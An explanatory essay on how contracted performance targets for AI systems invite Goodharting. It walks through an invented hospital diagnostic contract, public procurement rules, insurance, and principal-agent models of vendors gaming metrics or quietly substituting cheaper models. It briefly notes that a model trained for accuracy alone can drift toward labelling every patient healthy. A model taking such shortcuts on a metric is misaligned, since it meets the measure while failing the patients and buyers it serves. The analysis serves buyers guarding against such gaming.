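# Contractual performance metrics and Goodhart's law in deployed AI models

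## What a contracted accuracy target is, and why it can mislead

Many organisations that buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems write a performance target into the contract. The system must be, say, 98% accurate, or the supplier loses money. Such targets appeal to buyers like hospitals and city councils, which usually cannot inspect a model but can understand a percentage. But the percentage is a proxy for something the buyer wants more, such as sick people getting treated. A supplier can often raise the figure without making the system more useful, and sometimes by making it less useful. Economists and computer scientists discuss this problem as Goodhart's law, and they call raising a measure in this way Goodharting.

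### An invented contract

Suppose a hospital (the buyer) wants to catch a rare illness early. A software company (the vendor) supplies a model that reads routine blood results and raises an alert when it scores a patient as probably ill. The two sides agree that the headline metric will be accuracy, the share of patients the system classifies correctly. The vendor promises 98%, which is the contracted threshold. Before the hospital pays the installation fee, the system has to pass an acceptance test, a trial run on patients whose diagnoses the doctors already know. After that, the contract's service level agreement (SLA) sets measurable targets for the running service and the consequences of missing them. Here the consequence is a service credit, a discount on the hospital's next bill.

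Real contracts work in much the same way. Crown Commercial Service's *Call-Off Schedule 14 (Performance Levels)* (2025), a template for British public bodies, includes an example target of 98% of transactions processed without errors. Its worked formula subtracts the actual figure from the promised one, so a supplier that promised 98% and managed 75% gives back 23% of its charges. These figures are placeholders for services like payroll, not for AI, but the formula doesn't depend on what does the processing. Under the same template, the supplier writes the performance reports, and the buyer uses them to check the credits. Acceptance tests are similar. According to the UK government's *Model Services Contract Guidance* (2025), some payments are due only after acceptable test results, and the supplier normally runs the tests, though the buyer may watch and audit them. We therefore assume that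 the vendor does the measuring in the invented contract too.

### A thousand patients

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 patients seen in a month have the illness. The table compares a system that labels everyone healthy with a working model at two settings.

| System | Ill, alert | Ill, no alert | Healthy, alert | Healthy, no alert | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels everyone healthy | 0 | 10 | 0 | 990 | 99.0% | 0% | no alerts |
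| Working model, alerts at a low score | 8 | 2 | 40 | 950 | 95.8% | 80% | 17% |
| Same model, alerts at a high score | 3 | 7 | 2 | 988 | 99.1% | 30% | 60% |

A false negative is an ill patient without an alert, and a false positive is an alert for a healthy patient. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the system catches. Precision is the share of alerts that are for ill patients. The system that labels everyone healthy catches no ill patients, yet it exceeds the contract's accuracy target by one percentage point. The working model at its low setting catches eight of the ten ill patients but misses the target by 2.2 points, which costs its vendor 2.2% of the month's charges under the British formula.

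The score above which a model raises an alert is its operating point, and changing it may only require editing one number in a settings file. In the table, raising it from low to high misses five more ill patients, removes 38 false alarms, and turns a failing accuracy figure into a passing one. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through a real case, a model called ADNEX that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often recommend the more extensive operation once the estimated risk reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine needless operations for each cancer properly treated. By that standard, the low setting in the table is better, since it adds 7.6 false alarms for each extra ill patient it finds.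 Accuracy gives both kinds of error the same weight, so it favours the high setting, which misses seven out of ten ill patients.

A buyer could instead ask for a target on the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one. With 10 ill and 990 healthy patients there are 9,900 such pairs, and the AUC is the share the model ranks correctly. Neither trick in the table would work, because moving the operating point leaves the ranking unchanged, and giving every patient the same score yields an AUC of 0.5, the same as random guessing. But Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, even though a woman at extremely high risk would then get advice against the larger operation.

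The division would wreck calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk should turn out to be ill. In a test on 894 new patients, ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 but underestimated risk, with 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. The researchers then corrected the probabilities. This raised sensitivity, because more women now crossed the 10% threshold, but lowered accuracy at that threshold. If a contract had tied the vendor's payment to accuracy, correcting the model would have cost the vendor money.

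Precision has its own weakness because it depends on how common the illness is, as the clinical guide *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* also notes. If the low-setting model were used in a specialist clinic where 100 patients in 1,000 are ill, with the same sensitivity and false alarm rate, its precision would rise from 17% to about 69% even though the model had not changed. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a small set of measures and plots, including one that weighs the harms of the two kinds of error, rather than the single number used in contracts with a headline metric.

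### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law was originally about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks trying to control inflation tended to target whichever measure of the money supply had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and Charles Goodhart recalls in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2015) that the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year he said, more or less as a joke, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when policymakers start using it to control something. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on audit in British universities, *'Improving ratings'* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

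Strathern's version is snappier, but Goodhart's original is more useful for contracts because it identifies what fails. The hospital has noticed that accurate models tend to be good models, but this tendency fails once the hospital starts paying for accuracy. Goodhart adds that the authorities who set a target often want to show that it was met, and may not intervene when they see someone manipulating the outcome. The hospital manager who championed the purchase is in the same position.

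There is more than one way for the link to fail. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four, which often occur together:

- Regressional: choosing by an imperfect measure also means choosing for noise. The hospital signs with the highest scorer of ten bidders, part of that lead was luck, and the winner does worse in service.
- Extremal: at extreme values of the measure, the old relationship no longer holds. Among ordinary models higher accuracy went with better detection, but the contract demands 98%, and the easiest way there is almost never to raise an alert.
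- Causal: someone intervenes on the measure, or on a step between it and the goal, and cuts the connection. Doctors' correction slips used to track the model's errors, the hospital makes the slips tedious to file, and the recorded errors fall.
- Adversarial: another party with goals of its own exploits the measure. The vendor learns which archive supplies the acceptance test and trains the model on those patients.

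The regressional kind is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, treats it as the easiest to overcome, since Bayes' rule shows how far to mark down a high score. The damage depends on how the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models a measure as the goal plus this discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, the effect is very weak. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge discrepancies are more common than huge successes, then among the top scorers a higher score goes with a worse result. A hospital that chooses the highest-scoring bidder would expect slightly too much of it in the first case, but may pick a worse system than the runner-up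 in the second.

The adversarial kind of Goodhart's law best fits a vendor under contract. Manheim and Garrabrant write an agent's goal under an incentive as its old goal plus the payer's metric, a sum that leaves out the payer's real goal. They call one possible result the cobra effect, after a perhaps apocryphal story about colonial India in which the British offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

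### Six ways to raise a contracted figure

A vendor whose monthly accuracy is 95.8%, and who needs 98%, can do any of the following.

1. Improve the system, so that it finds more ill patients, raises fewer false alarms, or both.
2. Move the operating point, as in the table.
3. Change which cases count. The contract's definition of what enters the metric, and of what is an error, is its counting rule. If 30 blood samples were of poor quality and 25 of the model's 42 errors fall among them, striking those samples out leaves 17 errors in 970 patients, or 98.2%.
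4. Change who decides what was correct. The vendor's own reviewers might settle disputed cases, or a doctor's silence might count as agreement with the model.
5. Fit the system to the test. If every test draws on the same patients, the vendor can adjust the model until it does well on them and on nobody else. The usual guard is a held-out test set, meaning cases that the developer never sees and that serve only to measure performance.
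6. Take effort from whatever nobody measures, such as how fast the alerts arrive or how well the model does on children.

The hospital thought it was paying for improvement. Moving the operating point can still be what a buyer wants, since a ward with too few nurses might reasonably ask for a higher setting that produces fewer alerts. The accuracy figure is the same whether the change is Goodharting or good service.

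Most of these moves are older than AI. In *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, Hood and Piotrowska use the phrase "creative categorization" for putting items into whichever category makes the total look best, and they mention job-placement contractors who blurred the line between new jobs and existing ones. New York City's contract for gunshot detection raised a similar question about which alerts count as errors. Hood and Piotrowska distinguish gaming from fabrication, using a Soviet cartoon of a factory that met its target for nails, set in tons, by making one gigantic nail. This was gaming rather than fabrication because the nail was real and no rule forbade it.

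*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) summarises a study by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood of targets for emergency waiting times in English hospitals in the 2000s. Some hospitals put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Others cancelled scheduled operations to move staff into the emergency room, which took effort away from work the target didn't measure. Bevan and Hood also listed habits from Soviet planning that show up in reported figures. Results cluster around the target, and a wise factory director fulfils 105% of the plan but never 125%, for fear of a higher target next year. Similarly, if a vendor's accuracy comes out just above the target every month, at 98.1% for example, the buyer should ask why. The pattern would be weak evidence of gaming, since an honest firm may also stop spending once it has met its obligation.

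AI adds to the old pattern because training a deep-learning model already consists of optimising a measure, as Thomas and Uminsky stress. A vendor can train directly for the contracted metric, and training may then produce the shortcut without anyone at the company intending it. If 10 in 1,000 patients are ill, a model trained for accuracy alone can drift towards labelling everyone healthy.

### What would count as direct evidence

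To show that a contract led to Goodharting, an investigator needs three things. The first is knowledge of the clause, including its metric, threshold, counting rule and penalty, which is needed to work out what the vendor stood to gain. The second is a change in the vendor's behavior, such as a new alert setting, a new exclusion or a retrained model, that came after the clause or appears only for customers who have it. The third is a measure of quality that the vendor does not produce and that does not affect its pay.

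None of these is conclusive on its own. A clause proves only that an incentive exists. A vendor may retrain a model because better data came in. Poor results at a hospital may mean only that its patients differ from the ones the vendor tested on. A change in the contracted figure is not conclusive either. Hood and Piotrowska argue that once an incentive is introduced, values from before and after it are likely to stop being comparable, because any change mixes a real difference with a difference in reporting.

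The English waiting times come close to meeting the standard, though they involve a government target and no AI. The target was public, and observers documented how hospitals responded to it. According to Thomas and Uminsky, official figures had 90% of patients seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they were seen that quickly. Gaming probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since patients misremember and may count their wait from an earlier point than the hospital does.

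For a medical model, the outside measure has to include data on treatment decisions and patient outcomes, not just a second set of accuracy statistics. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can keep good discrimination or calibration after deployment and still harm patients through self-fulfilling prophecies. If a model predicts that a patient will do badly and doctors therefore withhold treatment, the patient does badly and the prediction is recorded as correct.

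The vendor's conduct is the hardest part to document because alert settings, exclusion logs and old model versions are usually stored on the vendor's computers. Under the Crown Commercial Service template, a buyer may ask for whatever documents it reasonably needs to verify the reported performance, but the contract gives no such right to researchers or patients.

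## What contracts and purchasing rules say about AI performance

The British template from the last section sets a percentage target for the service and a price for each percentage point missed. Public rules written specifically for AI mostly set neither. They let the buyer test the system but leave the figures to whoever drafts the individual contract, which outsiders rarely get to read.

### The American clause on language models

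The General Services Administration (GSA) is the US government's central purchasing agency. Since 19 October 2026, it has had a standard clause for contracts that supply federal bodies with large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots. GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", which makes it policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

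The first draft of the clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered AI capabilities in general. According to an alert from the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final version applies only where an LLM is a material feature of the product and handles government data. A federal hospital buying the blood-test model from the invented contract would have needed the clause under the first draft, but doesn't need it now. This leaves a gap, because a contracted accuracy figure makes most sense for models that sort cases into yes and no. The clause's main purpose is to protect government data, though, and performance is secondary.

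The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to put accuracy and objectivity first when users ask for facts. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The first duty concerns the contractor's conduct, so a model might get one factual question in ten wrong without any breach, provided the contractor had made a sensible attempt to prevent it. The records of that attempt are on the contractor's computers. Neither Will nor Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a blog post that describes the testing terms paragraph by paragraph, mentions a numeric accuracy threshold. An agency that wants one apparently has to write it into its own order.

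The strongest part is the government's right to run its own automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. According to Zava, these tests can cover the version that government staff actually use, with the same settings, and the contractor owes the government its best efforts in providing the necessary tools. A vendor therefore gains little by preparing a special version for demonstrations.

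A vendor can't game the open-ended criteria because it doesn't know what the government will measure, but it also can't tell whether it complies. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, collected reactions to the clause. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the language on accuracy and objectivity still left officials some room to pressure a vendor, although less than the drafts had. A numeric target would reduce that room but make Goodharting easier.

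The contractor must also tell the government within seven calendar days about any material change that degrades the performance or truthfulness of outputs, increases bias, or weakens the model's safeguards. Zava points out that the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, so the buyer may hear about it well after it has affected users. This also gives contractors an incentive to test updates less often, because they only have to report problems they identify. Nothing suggests that any contractor has done this, and the clause is less than two months old.

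When a model is replaced altogether, the contractor must also use reasonable efforts to let the buyer try the successor alongside the old model, for at least 30 days if the successor is a major version and 15 if it is a minor one. When another company controls the retirement date, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access. In a current example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that one of its Claude models would retire on 30 November, 61 days later. A contract that runs for several years may outlive several models, and the buyer can learn little about later models from an acceptance test that the first one passed.

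The government may suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. If the government terminates the contract for cause, the contractor may have to pay for decommissioning the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the June draft required written notice and a chance to cure before such a termination. Unlike a service credit that grows with each missed point, these remedies give a vendor good reason to avoid a conspicuous failure but little reason to care whether truthfulness is 94% or 95%.

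### Incentives and test data in federal guidance

Memorandum M-25-22, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), covers most AI that federal agencies buy, not only language models. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to renewals from the same date. It excludes national security systems and common commercial products that contain some AI, such as word processors.

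The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025) strongly encourages performance-based contracting, in which the agency describes the outcome it wants and leaves the method to the vendor. The agency can add a quality assurance surveillance plan, which sets out what the government will check during the contract and how, and may tie payment incentives to the plan's metrics. Before using these metrics, agencies "must carefully consider" whether they connect to the desired outcomes and whether the agency can measure how the system performs at the outset. The memo thus recognises that metrics can be poor proxies for outcomes, but still recommends basing payment on them. This is defensible, because a buyer that measures nothing has no leverage over the vendor. However, the memo gives no method for checking that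 the metrics connect to the outcomes, so an agency could comply by considering the question and proceeding without a test.

The rules on monitoring are firmer. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter or twice a year, and the vendor must provide the necessary access and time. When the agency runs an independent evaluation, it must use data it has defined itself. The data should resemble the cases the system handles in use and, like a held-out test set, should not be visible to the vendor.

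As an exception, agencies may let the vendor do the testing when that is "most appropriate", as long as they watch closely and, if practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce. An agency with few data scientists will probably want to use this exception. Two other useful protections are only encouraged: requiring a new version to meet performance standards before it goes live, and returning to the old version if the new one fails.

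An earlier OMB memorandum, M-24-10 of March 2024, dealt with test data more directly. When a system was tested on data that its developer might already have, including data the agency itself had released, agencies were to ensure, as appropriate, that the vendor was not training the system on those data. The memorandum is no longer in force. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, attributes this to an executive order of January 2025. GAO says the same order ended M-24-18, a 2024 memorandum on buying AI, although M-25-22 also states that it rescinds and replaces M-24-18.

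The old instruction survives in part. Keeping the evaluation data away from the vendor serves the same purpose, and where it works it is better, because the agency doesn't have to find out what a model was trained on. It fails if the data have already leaked. Suppose an agency published 5,000 labelled damage photographs in 2023 and tests bidders on them in 2026. Every bidder may have trained on them, perhaps without knowing. Under the old instruction, the agency was to look into that possibility, but the main text of M-25-22 does not include this step.

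### What federal buyers had put in their contracts

GAO's review is more informative about practice because its auditors read actual contracts. They examined 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025. The sample doesn't represent federal purchasing as a whole. All of the awards predate M-25-22, so they can't show whether the new guidance works.

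The problem in several of these purchases was the lack of a usable performance target, which a buyer must have before Goodhart's law can apply. Maven analyses aerial and satellite imagery to identify potential targets for people to assess. The Department of Defense first funded it without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability quickly. Officials then found that they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables, and they are now adding metrics and model performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts. GSA bought maintenance-tracking software to which the vendor added a chatbot that GSA hadn't asked for, so GSA had no requirements for the chatbot.

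The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted a generative AI tool to help communities draft plans for reducing disaster damage, and could meet its deadlines only by using an existing contract. That contract limited the AI terms FEMA could add, and officials told GAO they could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award in order to improve it. FEMA has since retired the tool.

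GAO's central finding is that the agencies were not recording such experiences. Officials at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at GSA said they did not systematically collect lessons from AI purchases because their policies did not require it. GAO says the agencies are therefore failing to pass on practices such as contract terms on testing. At FEMA, for example, staff noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, and they expected errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record, so another office using the same contract would not have known what to test for. FEMA later chose to continue with the vendor for another 12 months, but by February 2026 it had retired that system too.

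All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to change their policies. Even if they make the changes, the public may not learn much, because the repository of contract language and lessons that M-25-22 requires is open only to the executive branch.

### The European duty to declare accuracy

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to declare the systems' accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use they give customers (Article 15). High-risk is a legal category that includes many uses in hiring, credit and medical devices. The instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy (Article 13). The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not set a percentage, and in most cases the provider chooses the metric.

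A buyer can copy a vendor's declared figure into a contract, so the choice of metric matters. The vendor in the invented contract could truthfully declare 99.1% accuracy for a setting that misses seven out of ten ill patients. A careful buyer would ask for sensitivity and precision at the same setting, and might get them, but the duty to declare alone doesn't guarantee that the vendor will offer the most useful measure first.

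Under the Act's original timetable, the duty was to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the duty until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the first group and 2 August 2028 at the latest for the second.

Public bodies in Europe can also use the EU's model contractual clauses for buying AI, which a group of procurement specialists updated in March 2025. The clauses are voluntary. The version for high-risk systems turns the AI Act's requirements into promises by the supplier, and the parties fill in the agreed accuracy levels in an annex. The clauses leave acceptance, payment and liability to the main contract, so they don't specify what happens if the system misses those levels.

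### Terms that limit testing

A vendor's standard terms can take away a buyer's right to test. Software companies have restricted tests for decades. After the computer scientist David DeWitt published unflattering results for Oracle's database in the 1980s, Oracle barred customers from publishing benchmark results without its consent, and lawyers still call such terms DeWitt clauses. Amazon's cloud terms are milder. They allow customers to publish benchmarks if they disclose enough for others to repeat the test and let Amazon test the customers' own products in return.

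The obstacle to testing an AI model is often a general rule on acceptable use. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that companies' bans on misuse also deter researchers who probe models in good faith, because the companies may suspend their accounts. The same rule could hinder a buyer that wants to test how a system behaves under abuse.

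American federal buyers now have some protection. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the GSA clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including click-through terms. Under M-25-22, contracts must not stop an agency from disclosing internally how a vendor tests its system or what the tests found. This lets one office in a department warn another, but it gives a hospital or city considering the same product no right to the results. Private buyers have only the protections they negotiate. Zava recommends that they copy the structure of the GSA clause but warns them not to assume that they have GSA's bargaining power.

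### Insurance against a fall in performance

A few insurers cover part of the risk that a model performs worse than promised. The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold this kind of insurance since 2018 under the name aiSure. The vendor guarantees its customer a level of performance, and the insurance backs that guarantee. Munich Re's specialists examine the model and its test results before setting a price. Armilla, a Canadian company that began by assessing AI models, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. The policy covers legal costs and damages when someone sues a business over an underperforming AI tool.

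Armilla's policy can pay if the insurer judges that an AI model's performance has fallen below the initial expectation. A single wrong answer isn't enough. In an example the company gave the *Financial Times* in May 2025, the policy could pay if a chatbot that initially gave correct information 95% of the time later did so only 85% of the time.

An insurer loses money if it accepts an inflated starting figure, so it has a reason to check the vendor's tests, while an enthusiastic hospital manager may not. But the insurer isn't neutral, because it also saves money if it finds that performance has held up. Later performance is also hard to measure. To find out whether a chatbot is still right 85% of the time, someone has to judge its answers in conversations that may differ from those in the first test. If customers have started to ask harder questions, the figure can drop even if the model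 hasn't changed. An insured vendor also has less to lose when quality slips, unless the policy leaves it with part of the loss.

### Secret contracts and unseen conduct

Most of these documents are templates, guidance and law, and the contracts based on them are mostly private. For example, some vendors advertise a price per resolved customer conversation, but the definition of "resolved" that a large customer negotiates seldom becomes public. New York City's gunshot-detection contract, which has a written service level, is unusual because auditors examined it. The contracts that do become public therefore over-represent public bodies and deals that someone had a reason to investigate.

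Researchers could not learn how vendors responded to contracts just by reading more of them. GAO's auditors read 44 contracts and agreements and still had to ask officials what had happened under them.

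## Economic models of paying vendors for a measured result

Economists use principal-agent models to work out what a vendor would gain from each choice under a contract, even when outsiders can't see what the vendor does. In these models, a principal (here the buyer) pays an agent (the vendor) whose effort the principal can't observe. The agent then has an incentive to cut effort or quality, which economists call moral hazard. Economists can use the models to identify contracts under which Goodharting would be profitable, but not to determine whether any vendor has done it.

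### Two tasks, one of them measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) tries to explain why so few contracts contain performance pay. For example, homeowners rarely put a bonus for finishing on time into a remodelling contract, although delays are common and such clauses are normal in commercial construction.

Their model fits the invented hospital contract. Suppose the vendor's engineers spend *a* hours a week on the accuracy figure and *u* hours on something the contract doesn't measure, such as how well the model works on children. The hospital pays a fixed fee plus *s* for each unit of measured accuracy, and an hour of work adds one unit on average. If the work costs the vendor C(a, u), its expected profit is

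fixed fee + s·a − C(a, u).

The vendor adds hours of each kind until the next hour costs as much as it earns. For accuracy, this happens when the marginal cost C_a equals s. For the unmeasured work it happens when C_u equals zero, because the contract pays nothing for it. If the hospital now raises s, the vendor adds accuracy hours, but C_u must stay at zero. The changes in hours therefore satisfy

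C_au·da + C_uu·du = 0, which gives du = −(C_au / C_uu)·da.

C_uu is positive because each further hour on a task costs more than the last. C_au is the amount by which an extra hour on accuracy raises the cost of an hour on the other task. When the two tasks compete for the same engineers, C_au is also positive, so du is negative and stronger pay for accuracy draws hours away from the work on children. But cleaning up patient records might make both tasks cheaper, in which case C_au is negative and stronger pay for accuracy increases the hours spent on both.

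One example is C = ½a² + ½u² + ½au − 6a − 6u. The last two terms mean that the vendor does some work without a bonus, perhaps to protect its reputation. When s is 0, the vendor spends four hours on each task. When s is 3, it spends eight hours on accuracy and two on children, and when s is 6, it spends twelve on accuracy and none on children. Total hours rise from eight to twelve, so a hospital that checked only the total would see an improvement.

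If risk doesn't matter, the best rate for the hospital and vendor together is

s = V_a − V_u·(C_au / C_uu),

where V_a and V_u are the values to the hospital of another hour on each task. In the example the ratio is one half. If an hour of either kind is worth 4, the best s is 2. If the unmeasured hour is worth 8, the best s is 0, even though accuracy is valuable and responds well to pay. When the figure is noisy and the vendor dislikes risk, the best positive rate is lower still.

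Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a case where the buyer can't do without an unmeasured task, such as careful workmanship, and the vendor can move hours freely between tasks. With any bonus, the vendor then spends every hour on the measured task, and the job is worthless. Under a fixed fee, the vendor has no reason to prefer one task, so it divides its hours as the buyer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain the homeowners' contracts, since homeowners can't easily specify courtesy or attention to detail, while commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality. The argument assumes that the vendor will do decent work for a flat fee, rather than the bare minimum.

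Splitting up the job is another solution. In a version of the model with two workers, the employer does best by giving one the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and the other everything else. A hospital could likewise pay the vendor according to how fast its alerts are and pay a separate team a flat fee to check the AI model on children, so that the two kinds of work would no longer compete for the same hours.

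### Measures that respond in the wrong places

Effort can also be misdirected within a single task. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that contracts that pay for something other than the buyer's true objective generally fail to produce the ideal effort, even when the agent doesn't mind risk. Their efficiency depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

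A measure that tracks value on average can still be a poor basis for payment. Suppose the vendor can work on data from routine check-ups or from intensive care. An hour on check-ups adds 3 points to the measure and 1 unit of value to the hospital, while an hour on intensive care adds 1 point and 3 units. Averaged over the two departments, an hour adds 2 points and 2 units, so the measure looks like a fair proxy. Let *e* hours in a department cost the vendor e²/2. Ideally, the vendor would spend one hour on check-ups and three on intensive care, for a net gain of 5.

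If the hospital pays *b* per point, the vendor spends 3*b* hours on check-ups and *b* on intensive care. The joint gain is 6*b* − 5*b*², which peaks at 1.8, or 36% of the ideal, when *b* is 0.6. Changing *b* can't fix this because it changes both efforts in the same proportion. The vendor always spends three times as long on check-ups as on intensive care, even though intensive care is worth more, so the hospital needs a different measure.

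### Why a pass mark concentrates effort

So far the vendor has earned the same amount for every point. Many contracts set a threshold instead, so an improvement is worth something to the vendor only to the extent that it raises the chance of passing. Suppose the monthly accuracy figure is normally distributed around the model's true accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and the pass mark is 98%. A small improvement is then worth most to a vendor whose model has a true accuracy of 98%, and vendors far above or below that have little reason to improve. At 97.2% or 98.8%, the same improvement raises the chance of passing only about 14% as much, and at 99.2% about 1% as much.

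An all-or-nothing monthly target can also weaken a vendor's incentives before the month ends. With 1,000 patients a month, a 98% target allows 20 errors. A vendor with 21 errors after three weeks gains nothing by avoiding more, and one with only two has little reason to be careful. In an earlier paper, from 1987, Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that this problem disappears when pay rises linearly with results. In their model, an agent who watches results accumulate and can adjust at any moment then works at a constant rate. The British service-credit formula combines the two approaches. Below the target, each percentage point affects the payment, so a vendor stuck at 90% still gains by improving, but above the target further improvement earns nothing more.

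Flat pay above the threshold has some merit. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) recommends minimum standards in some cases because they reduce the pressure to push a measure to extremes. A salesperson who has met the quota has less reason to steal a colleague's credit. But Manheim warns that people grow complacent after reaching a target, and that limits can themselves become targets. After regulators capped airline crews' duty hours, airlines began scheduling crews as close to the cap as possible, and some crews may now work more than before.

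### Providers that can swap the model

Companies that sell access to language models can cut quality in a way most contractors can't, by using a cheaper model than the customer expects. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) argues that the usual prices encourage waste or skimping. A provider that charges by the token (a chunk of text) earns more from wordy answers, while one that charges a flat subscription saves money by giving worse answers. Paying for results seems the obvious alternative, and 2026 guidance from Amazon recommends it. A customer using an AI system for recruitment, for instance, would pay one price for each candidate successfully screened and another for each successful hire.

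The price has to be high enough to make the better model worth running. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, take two older models from a public leaderboard of coding agents. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeds on 61% of tasks at a cost of 27.03 per attempt, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds on 50% at 8.05. Suppose a client sends one task and pays *x* if it succeeds. The provider prefers the better model only if

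0.61x − 27.03 ≥ 0.50x − 8.05,

so x must be at least 172.5. The client then pays about 105 per task on average for work that costs 27. The price is so high because the provider saves 19 by cheating, and cheating lowers its chance of payment by only 11 percentage points.

The statistical contracts that Eden Saig, Ohad Einav and Inbal Talgam-Cohen proposed in 2024 address this hidden choice of model by using the results as evidence of which model produced them. The cheapest contract pays a set sum if the results pass a statistical test. For a fixed number of pass-or-fail tasks, the contract with the lowest expected cost pays a large sum if every task succeeds and nothing otherwise. With two tasks and the Claude figures, the sum is about 311 and the client pays 116 on average, compared with 211 if it paid for each success separately. A perfect record is stronger evidence of the better model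 than a single success, so the client can give the same incentive for less money.

Judging success also costs money. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts in which the client sees a free but crude signal, then decides whether to buy a better evaluation. Its experiment used three OpenAI models, with answer length as the crude signal and a comparison with GPT-4 Turbo's answer as the better evaluation. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report that the best contract for securing the strongest model, GPT-4o, paid $0.03 for a long answer without further evaluation. Under this contract, the client had short answers evaluated and paid $0.47 for those that compared well. The client did 14% better than under the best contract that paid by length alone.

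The provider's only decision in this setup is which AI model to run. A real provider could also pad or trim an answer to choose which of the two payments it competes for, which is the kind of gaming Goodhart's law describes. Inspection can cost more than it is worth. In one of the paper's examples, good work costs the provider 1 and brings the client 2, but verifying it costs another 1, so nothing is left for the client. Inspecting at random looks cheaper, and in theory the client could inspect almost never and promise an enormous reward when it did. Saig and colleagues regard that as unrealistic and analyse limits that rule it out, such as capping the payment after an inspection at the payment without one.

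### Clients who can leave at any time

Customers of AI services can usually cancel at any time. Velasevic and colleagues show that this causes both simple ways of paying for success to fail.

Under pay per success, if a client needs one problem solved and leaves once it is, the provider receives a single payment *x*, however many attempts it makes. The better model needs an average of 1/0.61 attempts, which cost 44.3 in total, and the cheaper model needs an average of 1/0.50, which cost 16.1. Expected profit is *x* − 44.3 with the better model and *x* − 16.1 with the cheaper one, so the provider earns 28.2 more by using the cheaper model. Raising *x* doesn't change this difference because it increases both profits equally. The cheaper model is more profitable whenever the ratio of success rates is smaller than the ratio of costs per attempt. Here the better model is 1.22 times as successful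 and 3.36 times as expensive per attempt.

This client may not lose much. The problem still gets solved, after an average of 2 attempts instead of 1.64, and at much lower total cost. The client is harmed if delay is expensive or if the check sometimes accepts a wrong answer. The example includes neither condition, so it shows more clearly that the contract fails to secure the promised model than that the client is harmed.

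All-or-nothing pay doesn't work when the client leaves at the first failure. The record then always contains a failure, so the provider earns nothing whichever model it uses. It expects to lose 69.3 with the better model and 16.1 with the cheaper one. A provider that foresaw this wouldn't sign, but one that has already signed can expect to lose less by using the cheaper model.

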